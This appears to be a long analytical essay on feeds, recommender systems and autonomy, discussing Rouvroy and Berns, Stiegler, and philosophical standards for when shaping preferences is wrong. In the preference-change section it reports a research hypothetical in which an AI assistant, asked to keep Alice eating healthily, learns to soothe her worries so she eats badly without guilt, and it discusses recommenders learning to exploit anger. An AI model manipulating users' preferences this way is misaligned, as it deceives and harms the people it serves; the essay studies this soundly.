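Vissers, Nikiforakis and colleagues ran a much larger test in early 2014, reported in *Crying Wolf?*. Their software posed as 66 kinds of customer, checking fares on the websites of 25 airlines twice a day for three weeks, from both Belgium and the United States. Some kept the airline's cookies, so the site could recognise a customer who had already looked up the same flight. Others carried cookies from luxury shops, discount sites or flight comparison sites. The researchers found no systematic price discrimination in more than 130,000 searches.

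Several differences that looked suspicious had ordinary explanations:

- Ryanair showed customers in the United States different minimum fares in only one of 42 rounds of searches. All the higher fares in that round came before the lower ones, so the price had probably dropped partway through.
- KLM's available flights changed so quickly that two searches a minute apart could give different results.
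- American Airlines charged about 19% more on its Argentine site, which reflected an Argentine tax.

The team did not explain why United Airlines charged more in Belgium than in the United States for the first 15 days and then sometimes charged less.

The test didn't exactly reproduce the Pisa story, because it covered flights between six and nine weeks ahead, when airlines have less reason to think a traveller is desperate. All the simulated customers in one country also shared an IP address, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed a fare increase applied to everyone at that address.

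Even so, a fare can easily rise by €50 in half an hour without profiling. Escobari, Rupp and Meskey (2018), in *An Analysis of Dynamic Price Discrimination in Airlines*, collected fares around the clock and found significant changes within a single day. The lower fare on the second computer could be another such change, or an old price that the site had stored. *Does everyone have a price?*, an article about attitudes to price discrimination, notes that many people suspect airlines of using their browsing history against them, and that there is no evidence for this. It adds that the technology exists and that companies can be expected to use it if it is legal and profitable. The tests by Schrader and by Vissers and colleagues are more than ten years old, so they can't show whether airlines do this now.

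The example would fit the argument badly even if it were true. The traveller already wants to go to Pisa and has spent half an hour comparing prices, so the airline has at most hurried the decision to buy. The traveller's alarm at the higher fare doesn't depend on a profile either, since they would feel much the same pressure if the fare had risen because someone else had bought the last cheap seat.

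Without the airline example, Rouvroy and Berns need another case in which people act before they have decided what they want. Autoplay is a better one, because the next episode starts without a request and people watched less when researchers turned it off. But autoplay does not need a profile of the viewer, since it can play episode four after episode three. A short-video feed combines automatic play with a prediction about the viewer, so it is the closest match to what the article describes.

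### The argument as premises

Rouvroy and Berns don't set out their argument in numbered steps, but it depends on five claims:

- People leave traces that they don't intend as messages.
- Organisations turn these traces into profiles without asking people about themselves.
- Organisations use the profiles to arrange people's surroundings.
- People respond to these surroundings before they have formed or expressed a desire.
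- Forming and expressing desires is part of how people become reflective subjects.

If all five are true, people have fewer occasions to become reflective subjects.

**Traces.** Much of the data used by feeds fits the description, since hardly anyone pauses on a post to tell X something. But some of the users Fedorova and colleagues surveyed did intend their actions as messages, because they had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

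Companies sometimes ask people what they want, as Facebook does with a small share of Reels viewers, but they infer most of the information they use. Rouvroy and Berns's description of algorithmic governmentality as "a-normative" is a more serious problem. Somebody has to set a goal such as increasing watch time, because it doesn't come from the data, and that goal is a norm. *Algorithmic governance*, a review of research on how algorithms order social life, describes companies continually testing designs to steer users towards more engagement and less friction.

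Rouvroy and Berns anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that designers' intentions shape these systems. They use "a-normative" to mean that the systems don't measure people against a general standard such as an average. In a later interview, *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics* (2020), Rouvroy adds that industrial interests determine what companies optimise.

The narrower claim is true of some feeds but not others. OneRec-V2 compares a person's viewing time with their own viewing of other videos, but one of Meta's predictions for Reels compares them with other viewers, which is a general standard. More widely, users rarely know what the target is. It's also hard to say how someone could break an engagement target in the way they can break a speed limit.

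Companies arrange feeds according to predictions, but it is less clear how much control this gives them. Rouvroy and Berns quote IBM's promotion of personalised marketing and a prediction by Eric Schmidt, then head of Google, that people would find it very hard to watch or consume anything that was not in some sense tailored to them. Rouvroy and Berns dispute that personalisation serves customers, and say that the real goal is to adapt people's desires to what is on sale. They pay much less attention to whether it works, and the companies making these claims have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

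Published results are more modest. Improvements to Netflix's recommender raised viewing only slightly, and Meta's earlier rules for identifying people's interests were often wrong. Rouvroy replies that profiles don't have to be true, only useful for making decisions. That is a good reply for loan decisions, because someone with an inaccurate profile may still be turned down, but it is weaker for feeds, where people can skip a video that doesn't suit them.

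The claim about desire is the weakest, partly because it has two meanings. If it means only that the offer comes before the request, it is true of feeds but also of radio and shop windows. Someone who hears an unfamiliar song on the radio may start to want it, but nobody would normally say that the radio had stopped them from forming a desire.

If the claim means that people respond without wanting anything in particular, it describes a real experience, such as noticing that a video is already playing, but not people's relationship to their phones in general. Most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set limits when they had the chance, so they had clearly formed desires about how much to use these apps, even if they didn't always act on them. The researchers didn't ask what they wanted to watch, so we don't know whether the feed determined that before they had thought about it. One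 way to find out would be to ask some viewers before the feed starts, and others only afterwards, to name something they would like to see.

Rouvroy and Berns's last claim, a philosophical one, is that occasions for becoming a subject are growing rarer. They concede that surroundings that spare people trivial choices might free their minds for more interesting or more altruistic work. They also observe that social networks produce "hyper-subjects", people for whom constructing and presenting a self has become almost a reason for living. They therefore reject the stronger claim that technology is dissolving the individual.

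Nobody has counted how often people have to say what they want, and any change found would depend on what feeds are compared with. Someone who watched whatever was on television in 1975 didn't have to say what they wanted either. In the 2014 seminar, Rouvroy made the much stronger claim that "there is no longer any subject in fact", which goes beyond what the 2013 article supports.

### Whether people notice and resist

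If algorithmic governmentality bypasses reflection, people should have trouble thinking about how it treats them. Pop Stefanija and Pierson (2023), in *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances*, studied what happens when people see some of what platforms have inferred about them. In 2020, they guided 47 master's students through requesting their data from a platform such as Facebook, Spotify or TikTok, using their right of access under European data protection law. The students kept diaries, listed the platform's inferences about them, and drew one portrait of how they saw themselves and another based on the inferences.

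The students said they had no control over their data or what the algorithms did with it, and no way to disagree. The researchers counted 159 requests for change, which they grouped into being able to see, to understand and to act. The most common request about data was to be able to delete it. The most common one about algorithms' outputs was to be able to state one's own preferences, which is close to what Rouvroy and Berns say such systems never prompt people to do.

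This is evidence against the strong claim that the reflective subject has disappeared. But the study supports the article's point about the statistical double. Before the study, 77% of the students had never requested their data, and some of what they received came in technical file formats with no explanation. They needed researchers, a diary with 15 questions and a university course on data and privacy to form a relationship with their profiles. The study shows that people want to resist profiling once they examine it, but not how often they do so unprompted.

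Rouvroy and Berns can answer studies of this kind because they explicitly deny that systems wholly control people. They say individuals keep their capacity to understand, to will and to express themselves. They claim that power now operates through profiles such as "potential fraudster" or "consumer", and no longer mainly through these capacities. In the seminar, Rouvroy also listed things that escape digitisation, including what people might yet do, and called them sources of "recalcitrance".

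This reply defends the argument against the evidence of the students' diaries. But if people's capacity to reflect is intact, the fact that a system ignores it doesn't show that their desires go unformed. That claim would need separate evidence, and the article's only detailed example is the flight to Pisa.

Another possible reply is that resistance gives the system more data. When someone presses "not interested" on cooking videos, they help the feed predict their behaviour better. Taken too far, this reply makes the theory impossible to test, because obedience and refusal would both confirm it. It also overlooks what the person gains. TikTok test accounts that used the button got far fewer cooking videos, which a viewer tired of cooking would reasonably call a success.

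But pressing the button changes only one person's feed. It gives users no way to question why the platform rewards watch time, or to find others who dislike the same thing. Rouvroy and Berns think the most important thing to protect is "the common", a space where people who differ have to address each other. Neither better privacy settings nor a feed that gave every viewer exactly what they asked for would create such a space.

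## Stiegler on automated anticipation and lost knowledge

Rouvroy and Berns argue that automated systems act before people have formed a desire, but they say little about how desires form. In the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler's theory of how this happens, people's expectations come from their memories, much of which they keep in objects, from books to databases. Companies that control these objects can therefore influence what people expect, and eventually what they want and what they know how to do.

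### How a listener expects the next note

When Ruth plays a tune on a streaming service, she keeps hold of the notes that have just sounded, since otherwise she would hear only separate sounds. The philosopher Edmund Husserl called this primary retention and counted it as part of the present. Recalling the tune the next morning is secondary retention, or memory in the ordinary sense. While listening, Ruth also expects what is coming, which Husserl called protention. If the recording stops one word before the end of the chorus, she notices the gap because she was expecting the word.

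In *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019*, Stiegler (2020) tells his audience that each of them is hearing something different, because each person's memories select what they retain from the lecture. Similarly, if Ruth grew up with folk songs, she may recognise a borrowed melody that her friend misses, and so expect it to continue in a particular way.

Stiegler's own addition is tertiary retention, which is memory stored in a technical object such as a score, a recording or the service's log of what Ruth has played. Such objects affect the other kinds of retention. A recording lets Ruth hear exactly the same performance twice, but she hears it differently the second time because the first hearing is now one of her memories. Stiegler abbreviates the idea as:

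A = R3 (R/P)

A is attention, R is retention, P is protention and R3 is tertiary retention. The notation is shorthand for the idea that the objects in which people store memories affect how they combine what they remember with what they expect.

### When the service expects first

Stiegler's book *Automatic Society* (2015) is largely about work. In *Automatization and negentropy* (2018), he summarises it as arguing that algorithmic automation has led to the decline of wage labour. The theory also includes a claim about anticipation, which he sets out in three steps in *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*. People produce traces by using a network. Software relates each person's traces to everyone else's almost immediately. The results then affect what each person remembers, and therefore what they expect and do.

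Suppose Ruth plays three quiet folk songs one evening. The service compares them with what other people play and queues a fourth. She might have thought of a song her sister used to sing, but the fourth song starts first. A week later she remembers the recommended song, and it has become part of what she expects from a quiet evening. The service has acted on a computed expectation before she formed her own, and has also supplied material for her later expectations. Stiegler calls this short-circuiting and concludes that it has become possible to "remotely control, one by one, the members of a network".

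This argument uses "expectation" in more than one sense. Ruth's expectation of the next note forms by itself in a fraction of a second, and the service doesn't interrupt it. The service predicts which song she will accept next, something she might consider for three minutes or not at all. Stiegler stretches protention further, to cover desire and the hopes that people in one period share. In each case, people look ahead on the basis of what they remember. But a service could choose all of Ruth's songs without changing how she hears a melody.

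### Knowledge that does not come back

Stiegler calls the result proletarianisation. He takes the word from Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, but uses it to mean a loss of knowledge, not poverty. He says that in the nineteenth century, factory machines absorbed workers' knowledge of how to make things. In the twentieth, mass media and marketing eroded consumers' knowledge of how to live. In the twenty-first, automated data analysis is replacing theoretical knowledge.

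In Ruth's case, the lost knowledge might be her father's. He found music by reading record sleeves and questioning shop assistants, and he learned which song to play next to keep a party dancing. If Ruth leaves all this to the service, she may never acquire his skill. Stiegler accepts storing knowledge outside the body, because he thinks nobody could build up knowledge without it. Proletarianisation occurs when knowledge goes into a machine and people never relearn it themselves. A pianist, by contrast, depends on a machine but has to learn to play it.

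Stiegler's favourite example of lost theoretical knowledge is Alan Greenspan, who ran the US central bank until 2006. *Author Spotlight*, a review of Stiegler's *The Age of Disruption*, quotes his view that Greenspan's testimony to Congress in October 2008 showed that automated financial decision-making had proletarianised him. The example is weaker than it looks because, by Stiegler's own account, Greenspan explained that the models relied on only twenty years of data. Someone who can identify that flaw trusted the models too much but can still reason about them. Greenspan also had an obvious motive for blaming the models.

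Stiegler nevertheless treats technology as a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for something that is both poison and remedy. In Plato, Socrates warns that writing may weaken memory. Stiegler agrees, but adds that writing also let Greek geometers set out an argument and check it step by step. He thinks people can fight a technology's harmful effects but never eliminate them.

Someone who knows an album well often hears the start of the next song in their head during the silence before it begins. They could not have this expectation without recorded music. A queue that the service assembles afresh each evening can't create it, because the order never repeats.

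### Where Stiegler parts from Rouvroy and Berns

Crogan (2019), in *Bernard Stiegler on Algorithmic Governmentality*, explains that Stiegler largely accepts Rouvroy and Berns's analysis but disputes that it describes a new regime of truth. Foucault used that term for the procedures by which a society establishes what it takes to be true. Rouvroy and Berns (2013) write of "the new regime of digital truth" in *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, the English version of their article. By the 2014 seminar, however, Rouvroy preferred to speak of a crisis of regimes of truth, because automated profiling needs no testimony, confession or trial. Stiegler and Rouvroy were therefore closer on this point than the article suggests.

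They still disagreed about what is missing. Stiegler thinks it is the step from fact to law, meaning from how things are to how people want them to be. The service's log may show that Ruth has played sad songs for a month, but that doesn't determine whether she should hear more of them. Stiegler borrows Kant's distinction between understanding, which analyses, and reason, which decides. He thinks computers can take over understanding but not reason.

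They also differed over what the system cannot capture. Rouvroy's list included unrealised projects from the past, the future, and human responses such as pity. Stiegler replied that everything can be digitised, but not everything can be reduced to calculation. A file can store every sound of a funeral song, for example, but the mourners still have to interpret it. Rouvroy accepted his distinction between understanding and reason, but insisted that illness, suffering and the empathy they produce matter too. She called the two positions complementary.

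Stiegler disagrees more sharply with Rouvroy and Berns about whether the system can last. Rouvroy and Berns say that errors can't throw it into crisis, because each one becomes more data. Stiegler told the seminar that it "can only lead to failure". He cited Frédéric Kaplan's argument that Google's commercial use of language, taken to its limit, would destroy the diversity of meaning on which it depends. A music service that steered everyone towards the same songs would likewise learn less about how listeners differ. But a company that noticed this could correct it, so the problem Stiegler describes might not lead to collapse.

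In a 2022 conversation with Athanasiadou and Klumbytė, Rouvroy used Stiegler's vocabulary to question his assumption that digital traces are tertiary retentions, like books and records. She argued that raw data add nothing to the memory that one generation passes to the next, because companies collect them by default and nobody selects them for their meaning. A daughter could learn a lot about her father from his record collection, but very little from a list of the songs he skipped. On the remedy, Rouvroy had moved closer to Stiegler and agreed that what matters about computation is how people use it.

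### Using automation to gain time

Stiegler opposed banning data collection. He wanted people to "disautomatise", or use the results of automation as material for decisions that no automatic process would have made. He and his colleagues worked with the French national library on software that helped people interpret what they read. A similar music service might let Ruth compare performances, annotate them and argue with other listeners about which is best.

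Stiegler's larger proposal, made in the seminar, was that if machines do more of the work, societies should share out the leisure for thinking that aristocrats once had. He called this "otium for the people". It would be funded by a contributory income, which would let people develop their abilities on condition that they also contribute to projects of wider value. His model was a French scheme, dating from 1936, that supports performing artists between engagements. A singer Ruth listens to might spend those months practising and writing songs. Stiegler counts this as work, though nobody employs the singer to do it.

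Stiegler tried to put these ideas into practice at Plaine Commune, an area north of Paris, in what he planned as a ten-year experiment. Moore reports in *Crediting Stiegler* that the most visible project was a clinic that tries to limit the harm of excessive screen time to young children. The clinic set up a local babysitting network after realising how often exhausted carers relied on screens. This was sensible, since advice about tablets does little to help someone too tired to look after a child. But the network is far from a new economy, and Stiegler privately called his local experiments a failure, blaming poor funding, politicians' short horizons and a lack of suitable projects.

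### Which claims evidence could overturn

Stiegler says that digital signals travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, about four million times faster than nerve impulses. This implies a reasonable nerve speed of 50 metres per second, but the difference in speed doesn't show that a service can anticipate Ruth before she can anticipate herself. At the speeds he gives, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a server 1,000 kilometres away and return, while a nerve impulse crosses 10 centimetres of brain in 2 milliseconds. Whether the service acts before Ruth decides depends on how long each takes to choose a song, and on whether the next one starts if she does nothing.

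The speed of prediction hardly matters with music, because a service that took a minute to choose the next song would still be ready before a three-minute song ended. Ruth would have three minutes to think of something herself, and she could still interrupt. The argument fits short videos better, because each leaves only seconds to think. But even with short videos, automatic play matters at least as much as fast prediction.

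Stiegler's claim that people lose skill is also empirical, and it is more important. To test it, researchers could randomly assign people either to choose all their own music for a year or to let a service choose it. Everyone would then put together an hour of music from an unfamiliar catalogue and report how much they enjoyed it. It would be good evidence for proletarianisation if the people who had relied on the service chose worse, and evidence against it if they chose equally well, or better because they had heard more music.

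The test would also have to allow for new skills, such as steering a recommender, which Ruth's father never had to learn. People don't always lose the ability to choose for themselves. Spotify listeners whose tastes broadened tended to rely less on personalised recommendations over time.

Other parts of the theory are conceptual. No experiment could show that a recording "is" a form of memory, though the idea may help people notice how records and logs differ. The claim that computers can't interpret is also partly a matter of definition. Stiegler defines choosing between interpretations as a break with automatism, so nothing a computer did automatically could count as such a choice.

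### Determinism, generalisation and evidence

Stiegler rejects technological determinism, the view that machines determine how people think and live, although his remark about remote control sounds like it. In the *Nanjing Lectures*, he says that technology conditions thinking without determining it. His warnings about the internet are also conditional, because he thinks a different politics could change its effects. This is a fair defence of his general theory, but it doesn't justify the remark, in which he claims far more power for technology than the small effects of better recommendations in the Netflix experiment suggest.

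Moore collects several criticisms of Stiegler's later work. David-François Sebbah finds its tone "almost oracular" and says it lacks both the careful reading found in the early books and enough empirical evidence to support its conclusions. Jean-Hugues Barthélémy objects that many of the terms Stiegler coined after about 2010 never became fully developed concepts. *Author Spotlight* adds that the events and statistics Stiegler cites as signs of social breakdown are almost all about men, which is a serious gap in a theory meant to apply to everyone.

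In *Digital individuation and the occlusion of the protentional system*, Pavanini makes Stiegler's ideas more specific. He argues that standardised online content shortens the future people can imagine and shrinks the community they feel part of, and that the two go together. Surveys could measure both. However, his main example is people addicted to gambling machines, who may differ greatly from ordinary feed users, and he acknowledges that the link needs more specific study.

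Moore partly defends Stiegler's tone, suggesting that exhausted people cling to certainty and that Stiegler may have been exhausted. This may explain why he wrote as he did, but it gives readers no further reason to believe him. Daniel Ross, Stiegler's translator, defends the content in his introduction to Stiegler's *The Neganthropocene* (2018). He points out that climate scientists also face accusations of undue pessimism, and argues that several crises now reinforce one another in ways no single science can describe.

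Stiegler's work lacks the kind of projections that climate scientists publish, which others can check against measurements. His forecasts about jobs came closest. In the 2014 seminar he predicted a "terrifying" ten years, and said that Amazon was buying ten thousand robots and would fire everybody. Ten years later, Amazon employed several times as many people. He could still be right about Ruth, because warehouse employment doesn't determine whether people forget how to choose music.

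## When shaping someone's preferences is wrong

Even if feeds change what people want, that may not be wrong, because teachers, friends and advertisers do too. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that such influence is unavoidable and often welcome. Schools try to teach children to value fairness, and public health campaigns try to make people stop wanting to smoke. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, add the example of software that orders maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't affect what students believe.

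So shaping alone can't be the wrong. But people still distinguish a good teacher from a cult recruiter, and philosophers usually explain the difference in terms of autonomy, which is roughly the ability to live by reasons and values that one accepts as one's own. They disagree about which influences damage it. Three imaginary cases help to compare their answers:

- Iris listens mostly to pop. For a year, her music service adds a little jazz, starting with songs close to what she already plays. She now loves jazz and is glad she found it.
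- Victor's feed shows him more and more posts that make him angry with his political opponents. After a year he is angrier, uses the app twice as much and trusts it more than any newspaper. He is glad too, and says he used to be naive.
- Hanna's feed plays home renovation videos and football clips, as it did a year ago. She wants exactly what she wanted then and has no complaints.

Most people would probably approve of what happened to Iris, object to what happened to Victor and hesitate over Hanna. A good standard should either explain these reactions or give people a reason to change them.

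### Endorsement on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known standard. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires about those desires, such as wishing they didn't want one. Frankfurt describes an addict who hates his craving but gives in to it as a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". On this view, people act autonomously when they want to have the desires that move them.

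Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires (desires about what to want) by design, because they rely on behaviour. For example, someone who stops on a video for twelve seconds may only have been listening to their spouse. Brown's conclusion that nobody can infer second-order desires from behavioural data is too strong, since people on X mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their stated values.

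Brown also thinks recommenders can help people find out what they want. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who rely on algorithms to learn about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that House took the recommendations as a question, which she then answered for herself.

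But such questions can mislead people who don't know why they see something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who notices a lot of conservative content in her feed. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives, but the content may have been recommended because of her neighbourhood.

Iris, Victor and Hanna all pass Frankfurt's test. Victor wants to be angry because he thinks the state of the country deserves it. Six months earlier he might have failed the test, if he was already losing his temper but wished he weren't. So a feed could get someone like Victor to pass just by influencing him for longer.

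The test also faces a regress. If Victor's anger is his own because he wants to be angry, something must make that second-order desire his own. A third-order desire could do so, but it would need a fourth to make it his own, and so on. If the second-order desire needs no further support, it isn't clear why it has more authority than the anger, since the feed could have produced either.

Frankfurt answers that people can end the series by identifying wholeheartedly with a desire. This plausibly explains how people stop asking what they really want, but it doesn't distinguish the cases, because Victor identifies with his anger as wholeheartedly as Iris does with her love of jazz.

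### Approval that the system produced

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem in their 2024 paper on changing preferences. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant soothes her worries about health because it has learned from training that this will satisfy her more than nagging. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

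People's approval of a change in their preferences is useful evidence that the change was good only if they are less likely to approve of bad changes than good ones. Suppose half the changes a feed makes to people's preferences are good for them, by some standard other than their approval. If people approve of 90% of the good changes and 30% of the bad ones, a person's approval raises the chance that their change was good from 50% to 75%. If the feed leads people to approve of 90% of the bad ones too, the chance stays at 50%.

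A company that measured approval could make this worse. One of Kanwal and Tran's proposed constraints on AI systems is:

regret about the whole period, judged by the person's final preferences ≤ a set limit

Suppose regret is scored from 0 to 10, and a feed fails if it leaves someone with a score above 2. A feed that partly converts Victor might leave him at 5 and fail, while one that converts him completely leaves him at 0 and passes.

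Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints limits the total conflict over time between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Suppose Victor's anger clashes with his wish to be fair-minded, adding one unit of conflict a month until he gives up that wish. A feed that changes his values in two months adds 2 units, while one that takes a year adds 12. If the limit is 5, only the faster change is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, which would have to rule out cases like this that the conflict limit allows.

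Iris's approval has the same weakness, because she judges jazz with a taste that the service helped form. Manufactured approval therefore leaves open whether a change was good or bad, and people need other evidence to decide.

We can't settle the matter by looking to a person's earlier preferences either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An assistant that judged everything by this ambition would push him into writing poetry and keep him at it even after he came to hate it.

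A company could ask people about a change in their preferences both before and after it happens. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and whether they approve of a change once it has happened. Victor would probably have refused to become angrier, while Iris might have agreed to hear unfamiliar music. But requiring approval at both times would rule out some valuable surprises. House could hardly have asked for recommendations that would make her question her sexuality. The companies also have a conflict of interest, since many users might want to spend less time on their platforms.

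### Preferences that fit the options on offer

Hanna's feed hasn't changed her, so a standard based only on change doesn't apply to her. The philosopher Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is more helpful. It discusses adaptive preferences, which adjust to the available options without the person deciding to adjust them, as in the fable behind the title, where a fox comes to believe that the grapes it can't reach are sour. If people learn to want only what they can get, giving them what they want doesn't show that they are well off.

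In the fable, the fox may wrongly believe the grapes are sour, or it may no longer like grapes of that kind. Similarly, Hanna may wrongly think the app has nothing else worth watching, a belief that a few good videos on other subjects could correct. Or she may have lost interest in other subjects, in which case those videos would bore her.

Some philosophers defend many adaptive preferences as rational. A violinist who isn't good enough for an orchestra may grow to love teaching, and it would be odd to call this love a mistake just because she couldn't have had an orchestral career. These philosophers judge an adapted preference by whether the person endorses it on reflection. By that test, Hanna's preferences would be fine if she endorsed them on reflection.

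It is hard to say how much Hanna would need to know first. Nobody can consider every video on a platform, so full information is too much to ask. But the fox in the fable had at least seen the grapes, whereas Hanna's feed may leave out things she has never heard of, and she can't reflect on whether she would like them. This comes close to what Rouvroy calls pre-emption.

Iris's case is easy to judge by this standard because her options grew. The standard is less useful for judging Victor's case, because the angry posts he saw probably affected him more than the calmer ones he missed.

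*Beyond Algorethics* (2025) discusses adding surprising, diverse or random recommendations to protect people's independence. These might help Hanna, but they would also shape her preferences. Anyone who supports them because they protect independence therefore accepts that shaping preferences can be good for autonomy.

### Hidden influence

Another approach is to judge an influence by how it works rather than by its results. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. They discuss a leaked Facebook document about detecting when young people feel "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". An advertiser who knew this could reach them when they were least able to resist. In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*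 (2019), they argue that the deeper harm of such practices is to people's autonomy rather than their finances.

This standard has a clear advantage over endorsement, because Victor's gratitude doesn't excuse a method that was wrong when the company used it. His feed worked covertly and exploited his anger. But the definition also requires intention, and the company may have wanted only to increase watch time.

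Iris's service was also covert, since she didn't know it was leading her towards jazz. It relied on people's tendency to like music that has become familiar, but calling that a weakness would imply that much musical education is manipulative. Hanna's feed conceals what it leaves out, but it isn't clear that it exploits any weakness or changes any decision.

Influence can also be manipulative when it is open, as when someone sulks until their family gives in. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as careless influence, exerted without concern for whether it gives people good reasons. By that definition, a system that promotes both jazz and anger because they keep people on the app would manipulate Iris as well as Victor, although Iris was luckier in what it promoted to her.

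### Nudges that update themselves

A nudge steers people without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. A cafeteria can nudge customers towards healthy food by putting the salad in front of the lasagne. The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for nudges that use large amounts of data to adapt continuously to each person (Yeung, 2016, *‘Hypernudge’*).

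Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows ambulances and reckless drivers alike, and stays the same whatever they do. If a driver ignores a direction from Google Maps, the app calculates a new route from the car's position and the current traffic. Google Maps is an example of a hypernudge, which adjusts to what each person does and to trends across the population, and sends data back to the company for other uses. One such system can steer millions of people at once.

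All three feeds work this way. If Iris skips a harsh saxophone solo, the service can try a gentler one. If Victor tires of one scandal, the feed can find another. If Hanna lingers on a cookery video but skips the next two, the feed can return to football. The concept of a hypernudge explains why such influence is harder to escape than a speed hump, but not which uses are wrong. Yeung also calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, but the experiments on recommenders mostly found modest effects.

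Google Maps seems harmless largely because the driver chooses the destination, whereas the company usually chooses a feed's goal. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* raises the question of whom a recommendation is supposed to be relevant to, since the user, the advertiser and the platform may all want different things.

Yeung doubts that consent solves this. According to one estimate she cites, reading every privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining why the healthier food is at the front, but the nudge might then work less well.

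The sign still suggests a useful test, which is to imagine that each company had to describe its method in a sentence users would actually read. "We will add some jazz to your music each week" would put off few people, but "We show you posts that make you angry because you stay longer" would put off many, probably including Victor as he was a year ago. Hanna's notice would read "We leave out subjects you haven't already shown an interest in", which some people would welcome and others would not.

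### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues (2023) study manipulation that nobody at a company intended. They examine four features that a definition of manipulation might include, but don't settle on one definition. The first is an incentive to change users, in much the sense that Krueger and colleagues use. The second is intent, which a system has if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective, whether or not it is conscious. The third is covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of the attempt to influence them. The fourth is harm, which an action does to someone if they would have been better off without it.

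| | Iris | Victor | Hanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if jazz fans listen for longer | Yes, since he now uses the app twice as much | Yes, if steady tastes make her easier to keep |
| Intent | Can't tell from the outcome | Can't tell from the outcome | Can't tell from the outcome |
| Covertness | She knows the service picks songs, but not that it is developing her taste | He may think the posts simply show what is happening | She can't see what the feed leaves out |
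| Harm | Probably none | Probably, though he would deny it | Depends on what she would otherwise have found |

Iris and Victor barely differ in the first three rows. Researchers could test for intent by changing how simulated users react and checking whether the system adjusts its recommendations to keep influencing them. But the result might be the same whether the system promoted jazz or anger.

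Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that angry posts spread partly because recommenders learned that anger increases engagement. They note that companies have had to lower the ranking of such posts. Other factors, such as what people choose to write and share, could also explain some of the pattern.

Asking whether someone was harmed separates the cases better, but harm has to be judged against a baseline. If the baseline were the person's starting preferences, Iris's love of jazz would count as damage and Hanna's feed would count as perfectly safe. Carroll and colleagues reject that baseline because people change anyway and many changes are good for them. Simulations have used "natural" change as a baseline, but that isn't neutral either.

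Judging harm also requires a view of what is good for people. Khosrowi and Beck argue that research on recommenders lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. Without one, a company can count Victor's extra hours on the app as a benefit to him.

### Whether people can still change their minds

The standards conflict most in Victor's case. Frankfurt's test gives no grounds for complaint because he endorses his anger, but tests of hidden influence and harm give several. In Hanna's case, they conflict because concern about adaptive preferences applies to what never reached her, while most accounts of manipulation cover only what was done to her.

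*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) suggests another way to distinguish wrong influence from acceptable influence. It treats philosophy as the model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. It describes recommenders as automated rhetoric, and says rhetoric tends to undermine people's ownership of their views. This distinction fits Victor, whose feed selected posts for their effect on him, whether or not they were true. It fits Iris less well, because people rarely come to love jazz through arguments.

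One test for changes in both beliefs and tastes is whether people can still notice a mistake and change their minds. Iris can still enjoy pop, compare it with jazz and lose interest in either. Victor has stopped trusting the newspapers that might show he is wrong, so his approval is weaker evidence than hers. His distrust doesn't settle the matter, since people should trust a newspaper less when they find out it has lied. It matters whether he lost trust because he checked the newspapers' reports or because his feed kept showing him people who despised them. Spending a month away from the app and reading other accounts of the same events could help him tell.

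Hanna can still change her mind, but her feed shows her little that might lead her to. We wouldn't learn much by asking whether she is satisfied, because she would probably say yes even if she were missing something she would love. To find out, she would have to see some of what the feed leaves out, and see it more than once, because she may not like it at first, just as Iris may not have liked the first jazz song.

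## User controls, slower signals and law

Attempts to improve feeds also test whether feeds displace people's considered choices. If they do displace them, giving those choices more weight should change what people see, and people should prefer the result. If people ignore the chance to make such choices, or take it and dislike what they get, their quick reactions may have been a fair guide to what they want.

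### Adding survey answers to the score

A company can keep its existing system and add people's predicted survey answers to the score, much as Facebook does for Reels. Take the invented prank clip and bicycle repair lesson, which scored 0.64 and 0.58 on engagement. Suppose 30% of viewers would say afterwards that the prank was worth their time, and 70% would say so of the lesson. With a weight of u on this prediction, the scores become:

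prank clip = 0.64 + 0.3u

repair lesson = 0.58 + 0.7u

The lesson plays first if u is above 0.15.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, observe that surveys inside feeds usually produce answers that are too few and too general to model what an individual wants. The system then has to infer the missing answers from behaviour. If it mostly learns that people who finish a video say they liked it, it might predict a 70% chance that a user would say they liked the prank and a 50% chance for the lesson. Giving any weight to these predictions would put the prank further ahead.

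Survey answers address premise 1, that systems learn mainly from fast responses. They do little about premise 5, because viewers can rate only what the system has already picked.

### Feeds that start with an interview

Language models let people describe the feed they want in plain words and get one that fits. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, argue that most people describe their feeds badly because they don't foresee the choices involved. One participant asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumours but didn't name a sport, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. When an automated interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

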